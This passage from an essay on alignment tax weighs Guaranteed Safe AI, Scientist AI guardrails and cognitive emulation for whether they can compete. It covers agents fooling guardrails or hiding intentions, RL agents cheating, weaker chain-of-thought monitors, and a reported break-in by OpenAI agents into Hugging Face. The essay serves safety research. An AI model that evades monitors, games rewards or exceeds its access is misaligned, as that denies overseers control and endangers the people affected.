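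This approach rules out every action that the verifier can't approve, including safe ones, much as in Christiano's example of the particle accelerator. The loss may be small for software, because programmers can often define exactly what a program should do. It would be much larger for an AI that advises patients. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that, where nobody can predict people accurately, the world model could include a range of possible behaviour and the verifier could require safety in every case. But almost any advice could be misread by some possible patient, so a strict verifier would approve very little.

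### Whether guarantees can compete

Dalrymple and colleagues claimed that AI with safety guarantees could plausibly remain competitive with AI without them. They mainly argued that the cost is spread over time, because good specifications and verification tools can be reused, whereas a developer has to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new model. If, for example, the tools cost $2 billion to develop and $20 million to apply to each model, while testing costs $200 million per model, the tools are cheaper in total from the twelfth model onwards.

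This argument works better for the industry than for the company that goes first, which would pay $2 billion while its rivals waited to copy the tools. A public funder could solve that problem. Reusing the tools also doesn't reduce the cost of running them. A verifier that can prove once that an AI will always behave safely adds no cost per answer, but one that has to check every output separately needs a new proof each time, and finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that strong guarantees were very burdensome even for simple properties of ordinary software, because they took highly specialised labour, but they expected AI to take over much of this work. An AI for this purpose could learn only mathematics and computer science and act only by adding to a library of proven facts, so it would have little chance to seek power. It resembles Hubinger's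 STEM AI, but it could help make other AI safe, which he thought STEM AI couldn't do.

Some researchers who expect ordinary deep learning to solve alignment think the approach focuses on the wrong problem. It requires a new way of building AI, supposedly so that the AI will do exactly what its specification requires. But nobody can write down exactly what people want, so the AI will also satisfy the specification's mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues agreed that writing specifications is difficult, because a measurable substitute for "harm" can fail under heavy optimisation, as reward models do. They replied that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI could help people write and criticise specifications.

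Another objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answered that an AI can endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This is a good answer to the claim that no accurate model could exist, but it doesn't show that people could have one they can read. The dangerous AI's model might be a network as opaque as today's, and Dalrymple and colleagues accepted that for human behaviour there may be a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and readability.

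### ARIA's change of direction

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, started the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government. Technical Area 1 of the programme develops mathematical tools. Technical Area 2 was going to support a team to develop the machine learning needed to use them.

In an interview published by ARIA (2025) on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the second phase of Technical Area 2 shortly before applications closed. He had already thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. The last four or five frontier models had improved so quickly that he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without a dedicated team. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the phase immediately.

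ARIA then moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to the mathematical tools, according to its revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*. It also concluded that countries were now less likely to agree in time on a "gatekeeper" workflow, in which a verified system checks a powerful AI's proposed actions. ARIA decided to work on making society more resilient instead. By June 2026, its *Safeguarded AI* page described a narrower focus on the tools and their use in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple had decided to become the programme's technical adviser.

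The first change is close to Ren and colleagues' recommendation to leave to scaling whatever scaling will provide. It also makes the approach more competitive, because a better general model will write better programs and proofs at no cost to ARIA. The second change is less encouraging, because a gatekeeper can't protect people from developers who refuse to use one. Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped that proofs would make agreement easier, since countries can check a proof without trusting each other, much as inspections have made nuclear treaties possible. ARIA's revised plan doesn't depend on such an agreement.

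Guaranteed Safe AI is therefore most likely to meet the competitiveness requirement in software, where ARIA has chosen to focus. A general-purpose assistant built this way would probably not be useful enough to compete, at least until someone can define "harm" well enough for a verifier. Nobody has measured how much the approach would reduce competitiveness in either case.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was one of Dalrymple's co-authors. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system that would understand the world without trying to change it. Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop this idea.

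"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" argues that an AI needs three things to pose the kind of danger it describes: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. The paper's proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and would affect the world only through its answers. Its world model proposes theories that would explain the available observations and gives each a probability. An inference machine then uses all these theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

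Suppose a wave of stomach illness hits a town. The world model contains two theories, dirty water and bad food from a market, initially assigned probabilities of 30% and 70%. Then new data show that most patients live in one district. The chance of this is 80% if the water is the cause and 20% if the food is. Multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for water and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for food, so the water theory now has a probability of 0.24/0.38, or 63%. A doctor asks whether closing the district's pump would end the outbreak. If this has a 90% chance of working when the water is to blame and a 10% chance otherwise, the inference machine calculates a probability of about 60%.

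Real questions involve far too many theories to add up this way, so the inference machine would be a neural network that learns to approximate the result.

Ordinary language models learn to continue text the way people would. If a water company writes that its water is clean, they learn that companies write this. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why the company wrote it. The water may be clean, or the company may want to avoid a lawsuit. Bengio and colleagues hoped this would separate what is true from what people say, so that the system wouldn't learn to deceive by imitating deceptive people.

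They also wanted to prevent the system from developing goals by accident. It would keep no memory of earlier questions, and its training would reward accurate probabilities, not anything that happens in the world afterwards. Questions could also include the assumption that nobody will see the answer, so that the system has no reason to prefer a prediction that comes true because people believe it, as an election forecast might.

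A theory could still contain hidden goals. The world model would initially halve a theory's probability for each additional bit needed to describe it, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. Bengio and colleagues thought this made the problem unlikely but wanted more research on it.

### More computation, better answers

Bengio and colleagues claimed that Scientist AI would become both safer and more accurate with more computation. Any consistent question has exactly one correct probability, given the theories' starting probabilities and the observations. Training reaches its best possible score only when the network gives that probability, and more computation can bring the network closer to it. The world model can also generate imaginary cases for the inference machine to practise on, so training data never runs out. Agents trained by reinforcement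 learning may instead become less safe with more computation, since more capable agents can find ways of cheating that less capable ones can't.

If this is right, the design fits Sutton's lesson well, because it relies on learning and scales with computation. But "correct" here means correct given the evidence, and no amount of computation would turn the 60% in the example into certainty without a test of the water. The network might also never find the right theory, a known difficulty of this kind of training that Bengio and colleagues discuss. And a guarantee about unlimited computation doesn't give the size of the error for a system of practical size. *The Sweet Lesson* lists as open questions whether the procedure provably converges and how good the approximation will be.

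Sutton's history is also partly evidence against dividing an AI into a world model and an inference machine. Bengio and colleagues used Go to explain the advantage of this division. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network, which can learn from games generated with the rules. AlphaGo's programmers already had the rules, but Scientist AI would have to learn the rules of the world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that systems with a separate world model have generally been less successful when they had to learn that model. They thought this might be because the models were not rich enough and efficient inference methods were new. To their knowledge, nobody had tried the necessary algorithms at the scale of frontier AI.

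They therefore planned two versions. In the short term, developers would fine-tune an existing frontier model to propose explanations and estimate risks. This version would start with most of the abilities of the best available AI, but also whatever that model had learned by imitating people. In the long term, they would train a system from scratch, which would give much stronger guarantees. This safer version is less certain to be competitive, because it would have to match frontier models with a training method that nobody has tried at that size.

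### Whether people would settle for answers

Bengio and colleagues proposed using Scientist AI as a tool for scientists, a guardrail for other AI, and a way to find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligence.

Scientists lose relatively little by using a system that only answers questions. The system can estimate the probabilities of several theories and propose the experiment likely to distinguish between them best. In the town with the outbreak, testing the water would be more useful than mapping another hundred patients. People then carry out the experiment and give the system the results. A system that gives good advice might also be enough to win in Kokotajlo's future of scheming factions, where clever strategy matters more than cost.

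But many customers want an AI to do the work, such as writing a working program, rather than estimate the probability that a particular program would work. Bengio and colleagues recognised that competition between companies and between countries favours more independent AI. They also explained that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and adding the result to the next question. A company with a very good Scientist AI would therefore need only a little extra software to sell an agent, and so would any rival that copied the system.

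They proposed to prevent this with technical guardrails, security and law. They also hoped that countries would agree more easily on rules against dangerous agents if many of AI's benefits were available without such agents. This may be true, but Christiano wanted methods that developers would adopt without an agreement. Using Scientist AI instead of agents would require an agreement to keep agents off the market.

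The guardrail avoids this problem because the customer still gets an agent. Suppose an agent that manages a company's computers is about to delete old backups to free up space. The guardrail estimates the probability that the deletion would violate at least one plausible reading of a rule such as "do no serious damage". If the estimate is 3% and the company's limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. Companies could use it with any kind of agent, so it passes the test of generality. The agent would be somewhat less useful, because the guardrail would block even actions that are harmful under only one reading of the rule.

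The guardrail's cost is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues required the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, because a cleverer agent might fool it. If it used as much computation as the agent, it would double the running cost, like the software writer's checker, unless it checked only the riskier actions. According to *The Sweet Lesson*, Bengio believes the cost will be competitive with that of running the agent, but he and his colleagues had not measured it when they published the plan.

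Scientist AI would probably not be useful enough to replace agents, whatever it costs, but it might meet the competitiveness requirement as a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that more research is needed on whether it would work against an agent that hides its intentions, and they suspected that strong guarantees would also require limits on how developers design the agent.

### Cognitive emulation

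Conjecture, an AI company in London, wanted developers to completely change how they build AI. In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), it proposed systems that reason the way people do, using steps their makers understand. Such a system would be good at chess for the same reasons people are.

The proposal would reproduce the logic of human thought rather than copy a brain, and a given step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code. Conjecture called any computation that works without anyone knowing how "Magic", a category that includes most of modern machine learning. Some Magic would be unavoidable, but developers would keep it to a minimum and record where they used it. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers have to mark any code that lacks the language's usual safety guarantees.

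A system for handling insurance claims might read the claim in one step, find the relevant part of the policy in a second, compare the two in a third, and draft a decision with reasons in a fourth. Only the first step needs a neural network, to read handwriting. If the system refuses a valid claim, an engineer can find the step that went wrong.

Conjecture argued that society has long experience with human abilities and failures, and that laws and institutions assume them. Those institutions could therefore handle a system limited to human abilities. Conjecture didn't claim that people are especially trustworthy. Any organisation that relies on people should be able to replace them with such systems without much change in how it behaves, and Conjecture used this to test whether somebody had built a cognitive emulation or just a slightly fancier unaligned AI. The finished systems would then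 speed up research on aligning more powerful ones.

Conjecture admitted that its approach was a slower path to AGI, and compared AlphaZero with the weaker Deep Blue, which took a great deal of specialised human work. In effect, it accepted Sutton's bitter lesson but chose the less competitive approach for the sake of safety.

In a December 2022 discussion with Christiano, Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture expected that people who trained models without examining them would have a head start over people who were careful about what happened inside the models. He also expected developers to put only 1–5% of their total investment into alignment, while Christiano expected 5–50%.

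### What became of the plan

Readers of *Cognitive Emulation* on LessWrong asked whether the system would be competitive with ordinary deep learning and, if not, how it would be adopted. One suspected that the plan depended on lawmakers banning the alternative. Another thought that a cognitive emulation would be harder to build than any other AGI because it resembled approaches that had failed before deep learning. In that reader's view, by the time it could help with alignment, some other system would probably have become useful for that, and soon afterwards dangerous.

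One reader thought the plan came too late. He said that even a project aiming to finish within five years of the best AI would have had to start much earlier, and that he would have liked the plan better seven years before. Someone replied that the first human genome took ten years to sequence, and that a competitor who started nearly seven years in, with a different technology, finished at about the same time. A project that starts late can sometimes catch up, but this competitor did so with a faster method, while Conjecture had described its own method as the slower one.

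Other readers doubted that the system would be safe. A computer might run many copies of it at high speed, and laws and institutions do not account for a thousand humanlike workers who do years of thinking in a day. Defenders pointed out that engineers could read and edit the system far more easily than a human brain. One also thought the plan was worth trying, even if it would probably fail, because it was so different from other research.

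Conjecture gave few technical details because it didn't want to help others in the race. In December 2024 it published a roadmap for "Cognitive Software", which Longterm Wiki reproduces from the company's site. In August 2026, Conjecture's website still contrasted cognitive emulation with the "risky" path of training a superintelligent model and giving it tools, but the steps it listed were more modest. Developers would train language models for specific, predictable tasks, build systems from components that use these models sparingly, automate real workflows, then move on to harder ones.

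This is a plan for reliable business software, and it could well succeed as one. It depends more on the current paradigm than the 2023 plan did, because it now uses language models for part of the work. Conjecture can use better models as other companies develop them, provided it limits each one to a small task.

Cognitive emulation, as a way to build the most capable AI, fails all three parts of Christiano's competitiveness requirement. It needs new engineering for each kind of work, because the steps for handling insurance claims wouldn't help with designing a bridge. It takes longer to reach the same ability. It also rules out the technique behind today's best systems, a large network trained from end to end. It is the only one of the three programmes whose supporters conceded that it would be slower.

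### Known and unknown costs

Weight-sparse networks are the clearest example of a design shown to be uncompetitive, at least with current training methods. Conjecture's concession that its path is slower is weaker evidence, because the delay could be two years or twenty. For the other designs, the case that they are uncompetitive rests on arguments about what they leave out.

| Design | Works with whatever AI wins | Cost | Usefulness |
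|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse networks | No | Measured: 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Similar, if the developer pays for the computation |
| Cognitive emulation | No | Higher, by Conjecture's account; amount unknown | Probably good for routine work with clear steps |
| Scientist AI instead of agents | No | Unknown | Good for science and advice, poor for work that needs action |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Yes | Unknown | Depends on how many safe actions it blocks |
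| Guaranteed Safe AI for software | Yes | Unknown; should fall as AI gets better at proofs | Good where a precise specification exists |
| Guaranteed Safe AI for a general assistant | Yes | Unknown | Poor until someone can specify harm |

Anyone who sets aside all six designs for the same reason treats the lack of a measurement as a bad result. Critics also call this self-fulfilling, since few people will fund measurements of a design the field has already dismissed.

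Some of the missing figures would not be very expensive to get. Researchers could give an agent a few thousand tasks with known dangers, then compare the short-term version of Scientist AI with an ordinary language-model monitor that uses the same amount of computation. If Scientist AI caught more harmful actions and blocked no more safe ones, it would be better than what developers can already use, with no higher alignment tax. For Guaranteed Safe AI, researchers could measure how often a verifier finds a proof for a translated program and how much longer the work takes than an unverified translation.

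Neither experiment would conclusively test the long-term plans. Testing a fine-tuned guardrail reveals little about a system trained from scratch, and success with software wouldn't make "harm" easier to define. For cognitive emulation, researchers could run a component-built system and a general agent on the same insurance claims and compare their errors, computation and engineering time. They would have to repeat the comparison whenever a better general model appeared, because the agent would improve immediately, while engineers would have to rebuild parts of the other system.

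## Objections to the requirement itself

Under the competitiveness requirement, being slower or less useful than its rivals counts heavily against an AI. Some critics think it shouldn't, either because they would rather win or prevent the AI race than compete in it, or because they think the requirement leads researchers to work on the wrong things.

### Strategies that don't need it

MIRI's older strategy was to build one aligned AI and use it to make the world safe before anyone could build a dangerous one. Wei Dai compared this with Christiano's approach in an online discussion and pointed out that MIRI's AI didn't have to match every other design in every domain. Either mainstream researchers would switch to MIRI's design, or its AI would be so much better in a few important domains that nobody could challenge the people who controlled it. For example, an AI far better than any other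 at finding and repairing software flaws might protect the world's computers from hostile AI, even if it was bad at medicine and writing novels.

MIRI had earlier hoped to build an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had longer to think, and then act on it. Yudkowsky later preferred a first AI that does only limited tasks, according to a participant in the discussion of Taylor's account. Another participant wanted to build the minimum AI that could stabilise the world, and then use the time gained to decide what to do with the future. A first AI that has fewer things to do has less need to compete with other systems.

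Whether an aligned AI must be competitive depends on how suddenly AI improves. Yudkowsky expected abrupt jumps, so the first team to build very powerful AI might have no close rivals. Christiano expected gradual progress, with several developers reaching each stage at about the same time. No team would then get a decisive lead, and an aligned AI would have to survive among unaligned ones.

Christiano told Dai that he would prefer to compete with unaligned AI rather than count on one group taking control, but that this wasn't really a requirement of his approach. He thought anyone comparing the difficulty of two approaches should give them the same goal. If a decisive lead is enough for MIRI, it is also enough for amplification, which could then also be slower than its rivals.

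MIRI's and Christiano's approaches both divide thinking into small steps, but they would need different kinds of efficiency. MIRI wanted steps explicit enough to run on a computer, such as one logical deduction, and the resulting system had to be efficient enough to gain a decisive lead. Christiano's steps were tasks for a person, and the process only had to be efficient enough to use during training, because a trained network would do the work afterwards.

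Another participant thought that neither approach was likely to deliver competitive AI. According to this participant, MIRI hoped for insights that would make AI plainly better, as Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect had given researchers a better tool, while Christiano hoped to make AI safe with almost no loss of competitiveness. The participant expected safety to reduce performance so much that a careful project could compete only if it was the front-runner.

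MIRI no longer plans to win the race. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an online post by an outside observer, reports that MIRI's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at about 99% and want to stop AGI research entirely. They expect to fail but consider this the least hopeless option. The post adds that nearly everyone else who has thought seriously about the risk, including Christiano, gives a much lower figure. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued for an international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

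A halt doesn't need competitive alignment either, because governments would stop the dangerous rivals. The requirement therefore applies only to some safety strategies. But the alternatives have demanding conditions too. MIRI's old plan needed a decisive lead, which no leading American developer has, because they are only a few months apart. A halt needs governments to agree to it and enforce it. A developer that can't count on a decisive lead or a halt still needs a competitive way to align its AI.

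### A standard that may be impossible to meet

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented under *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* that Christiano's demands for secure, competitive and scalable methods seemed very difficult to satisfy and not strictly necessary for a good outcome. Christiano wanted to start with demands that would be sufficient if met, and relax them only after finding a fundamental obstacle. Shah worried that the demands might be impossible to meet and that no one would be able to tell.

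In his security example, researchers might spend years looking for a way to be sure that an AI is robust. It may be impossible to know this in advance, even if in practice every AI that people train turns out to be robust enough never to fail catastrophically. The researchers would then find neither a method nor an obstruction, and most of their work would be useless.

A strict competitiveness requirement could delay usable safety methods. Suppose a method adds 15% to costs, which developers would accept. Researchers who insist on at most 1% might spend five years looking for a cheaper method, without finding one or showing that none exists, while nobody turns the 15% method into something a company could use.

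In the post Shah was answering, Christiano had already written that it is very hard to say in advance what is possible. He saw no fundamental obstruction and thought there was a significant chance that the problem was solvable, perhaps after slightly weakening the goals. If there was an obstruction, he thought that finding it would be useful in itself.

Shah doubted that researchers could find such an obstruction. He thought they would have to rely mainly on conceptual thinking, because theory and experiments can build intuitions about what is hard but seldom settle what is impossible in the real world. Putting the objection that way made him less confident in it, since conceptual thinking has occasionally been very important.

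Dai had another reason to doubt that anyone would find a fundamental reason why an AI can't be both efficient and aligned. Such an AI almost certainly exists among all possible AIs, Dai argued, but it will probably take much more time and money to build than an unaligned one, for many messy reasons. A proof that one kind of AI can't be aligned would cover only a tiny part of the possible designs. Christiano thought that such a limited result would be enough, because people working on that kind of AI might switch to another or agree that the world needed other protections from it.

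Taylor predicted in this discussion that within ten years repeated failures would amount to something close to an obstruction. Almost ten years later, researchers have neither a general method that meets Christiano's demands nor an agreed reason why one can't exist. They have measured how much competitiveness particular methods lose, but a large loss for one method doesn't rule out another with a smaller loss. So far, Shah has been right that impossibility is hard to prove.

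That doesn't mean the effort was useless. Christiano helped develop RLHF, which is cheap but neither secure nor scalable. He evidently treated his demands as a long-term aim and was willing to work on methods that met only some of them. Shah's hopeful scenario also depends on AI being reliable in practice without anyone having shown that it would be. That became harder to count on after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though the break-in was far from a catastrophe.

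A field can pursue both standards. Suppose the strict search has a one-in-three chance of success, roughly Christiano's lower estimate in 2019. Suppose a looser search has an 80% chance of finding a usable method, and that method has a 50% chance of being good enough, so the search has a 40% chance of success overall. If the two searches' chances are independent and dividing the researchers doesn't lower them much, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60%. Shah's objection is therefore a good reason to let some researchers use the looser standard, but it gives little reason for everyone to abandon the strict one.

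### Many small costs

Dai thought Christiano was too optimistic even in hoping that aligned AI could match the efficiency of unaligned AI. Dai argued that an aligned AI will be more complex, and therefore more expensive to design, program, maintain and protect.

Dai compared an aligned AI with one that only wants to make paperclips. The aligned AI needs a human controller or some process for working out what people value, and an attacker might deceive the controller or feed the process false information. The paperclip AI doesn't have this weakness. Developers also have to keep improving the aligned AI without losing its connection to values that are complicated and partly unknown.

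Dai expected AIs to face difficult questions about how to improve themselves or merge with each other safely. Aligned AIs that defer to people might have to wait for slow humans to answer these questions while unaligned AIs moved ahead. Another participant replied that unaligned AIs may have complicated goals too, since careless training doesn't necessarily produce a goal as simple as making paperclips, and they may need just as long to work out what those goals imply.

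Christiano had never expected alignment to be free, but he saw no reason why the extra cost should be closer to 1,000% than to 0.1%, and found both plausible. Ordinary safety engineering is clearly expensive, but he was trying to prevent a special kind of failure, in which an AI ends up controlling a large share of the world's resources. It was less obvious to him that preventing this had to be expensive.

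Dai's list of costs doesn't settle the matter, because the number of costs is a poor guide to their total. Ten costs of 3% each compound to about 34%. If training computation grows fivefold a year, that is a delay of a little over two months, which would use up much but not all of a typical American lead.

Recurring delays are more serious than one-time delays. If a developer takes 10% longer than its rival on each new generation because it checks that the AI is still aligned, it will be one generation behind after ten. Dai's point about revising an AI safely is therefore more worrying than his point about designing one, unless the checks become quicker with practice.

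Dai also saw a problem with aligning one technique at a time. Even if researchers have an efficient method for aligning AIs built with technique A and another for technique B, somebody might combine A and B into a more powerful AI that neither method can align. Ten techniques form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so researchers can't study every combination separately. Christiano expected that methods for A and B would often work together, but he admitted that his plan had little chance of success without new general ideas.

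The alignment taxes measured since then give some support to both. The low tax for RLHF is hard to reconcile with the view that the tax must be high, but it has been high for weight-sparse networks and for safety training of reasoning models. Dai's objection is strong against anyone who expects no tax, but much weaker against Christiano's hope that the tax will shrink as a share of the total, because none of Dai's reasons shows that it must grow in proportion to the AI.

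Dai didn't want Christiano or MIRI to stop their work, but he thought people should also look for ways to reduce the risk from AI that don't depend on the same conditions. Christiano agreed that improving institutions was a serious alternative. He kept working on alignment partly because he was better suited to it and partly because it might succeed even if people failed to coordinate.

They disagreed more about how much competitive alignment would achieve by itself. Christiano defined *P*₁ as the probability that people learn to coordinate effectively before AI arrives that would be catastrophic if unaligned, and *P*₂ as the probability that they do so before the next danger of that size, such as a destructive new technology. In his view, solving alignment improves the chance of a good future by 1 − *P*₁ if there is no next danger, but by only *P*₂ − *P*₁ if there is one.

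With *P*₁ at 20% and *P*₂ at 70%, the improvement is 50 percentage points instead of 80. Christiano argued that later dangers would reduce the value of alignment by at most half, which Dai thought was too optimistic. If *P*₂ is only 40%, the improvement is 20 points, a quarter of the original 80. The more pessimistic someone is about coordination after aligned AI arrives, the stronger the case for working on coordination now.

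### Whether neglect decides the winner

If funders and researchers support only methods for the leading paradigm, other designs may never receive the investment that would make them competitive. People would then cite those designs' poor performance as proof that ignoring them was right.

Sara Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, described something similar in the history of computing. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example of an idea that lost is the neural network. Most of the necessary algorithms existed decades before researchers widely accepted deep networks as promising, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications these networks need, because data had to pass through a single channel between processor and memory.

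During the decades when neural networks were neglected, most mainstream researchers worked on symbolic AI, the approach behind expert systems. It suited the programming languages they used, LISP and Prolog. Graphics processors, developed for video games and animation, could do many of the simple calculations in neural networks at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to use them for this purpose. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics processors.

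Hooker's history complicates Sutton's. Neural networks could eventually use far more computation than their rivals, but only once people had the right machines. A funder who judged them in 1990 by their performance on ordinary processors would have been correct to call them uncompetitive at the time, but badly wrong about the following decades.

Hooker expected the problem to get worse as chips became more specialised. Developing a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million, so companies designed chips for the networks that customers already used. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that because today's chips suit transformers, people may neglect text diffusion models, which write by gradually refining a passage.

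The hardware lottery may also partly explain why one safer design, the weight-sparse network, needs so much more compute than a dense network. Hooker noted in 2020 that the available chips couldn't take advantage of networks in which scattered weights are zero, and expected later chips to correct this. Better chips might therefore close part of the gap, though Gao and colleagues expected some of it to remain.

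The best reply to the charge of neglect is that safety researchers have too little money to decide which design wins. The £18 million that ARIA moved to its mathematical tools would not cover the development of one new chip, even at the low end of Hooker's cost range. Companies decide which designs get most of the investment, based on what sells. If safety researchers supported a different design, it would still lose in most cases.

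*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) suggests that researchers with little money can have some influence by writing algorithms and software for types of chip that are not yet widely available, which also helps to create a market for those chips. This plan is realistic for sparse networks, because ordinary AI companies also want cheaper computation, but less promising for a design that only safety researchers want.

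People may also follow the leading paradigm for reasons unrelated to its merits. A doctoral student who wanted more variety in alignment research recalled a debate at a large AI conference in 2019. Most of the audience voted against the proposition that AI researchers should continue to focus mostly on machine learning, yet most of the conference's papers were about it. Someone suggested, to laughter, that people wrote such papers because those got published.

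Shah told the student that the right amount of variety depends on the size of the field. A million alignment researchers should certainly spread out over many approaches, while five almost certainly shouldn't. He thought the field was still small enough that it should concentrate on the dominant paradigm, leave the search for new paradigms to the much larger number of AI researchers, and switch if a new one succeeded.

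The field has grown since then, so Shah's argument now supports more variety than it did. The objection is strongest for designs that are underfunded and have not had a fair trial. It is weakest for designs that leave out something customers want, such as the ability to act, because people who want an agent won't be satisfied with an adviser even if more investment makes it cheaper.

### Methods fitted to the wrong paradigm

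Researchers usually judge competitiveness against language models, because the most capable systems grew out of them. Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he granted that they use massive computation but said they also contain a great deal of human knowledge, from text that people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, because such systems can always get more data by acting. Language models would then be surpassed as chess programs based on human understanding were.

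Learning to predict text is an inefficient way to learn most tasks. Someone who asks for the date of a battle hardly cares how the answer is spelled. But a model trained to predict text gets no indication that the date matters more than whether the writer used the British or American spelling of "colour". An agent that learns directly from success at the task can ignore the spelling, so it may need fewer resources to become equally good.

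Suppose the most capable AI in 2035 learns mainly by acting in real and simulated environments, and reasons without words. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would have nothing to read. Training the AI to reason through written safety policies would also be difficult if it had learned little language. A company might have spent ten years making these methods cheap and then find that they don't apply to this AI.

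Other methods would probably still work after the change. In 2017, before RLHF became a standard method for language models, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human comparisons to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People only had to watch short clips and choose the better one. The method depends on people being able to judge behaviour, which would still be a problem in 2035, but it doesn't require an AI that learned from text.

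Christiano's requirement already forbids relying on one kind of AI, so this objection applies more to how researchers use the requirement than to the requirement itself. In practice the two are hard to separate, because researchers can test a method only on AI that exists, and developers will find a test on the leading system most convincing.

The student who argued with Shah pointed out that AI researchers had been excited about expert systems in the 1980s and about a family of Bayesian methods around 2010, before deep learning became popular. Several prominent researchers, including Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, thought AI would need to revive symbolic or Bayesian approaches, perhaps combined with neural networks.

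Shah agreed that fashion misleads researchers, but argued that if there are a hundred other plausible directions, betting on the leading one can still be better than guessing its successor. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who predicted that the next big thing would be something already described in published papers, and that many claims to have found it would fail first. Shah also thought that combining neural networks with symbolic methods would create few new alignment problems. People who doubt deep learning tend to expect AGI later, whereas alignment work is generally more useful if AGI comes soon.

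Shah's bet has done well so far. Hooker wrote in 2020 that larger networks were bringing diminishing returns in many areas, and compared trying to reach human intelligence this way to building a ladder to the moon. Since then, systems that grew out of language models have improved enormously. But Sutton's claim is about the long run, so a few years of success for language models can't refute it, just as the success of hand-built chess programs in the 1970s didn't show that they would always win.

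Language models may also slowly become something closer to what Sutton wants. The reinforcement learning that developers add after text prediction is already a form of learning from experience. As this stage grows, safety methods that depend on imitation or readable reasoning may gradually stop working. OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its earlier models may be an early sign. Researchers can look for this problem now by testing whether a safety method still works on models trained with much more reinforcement learning.
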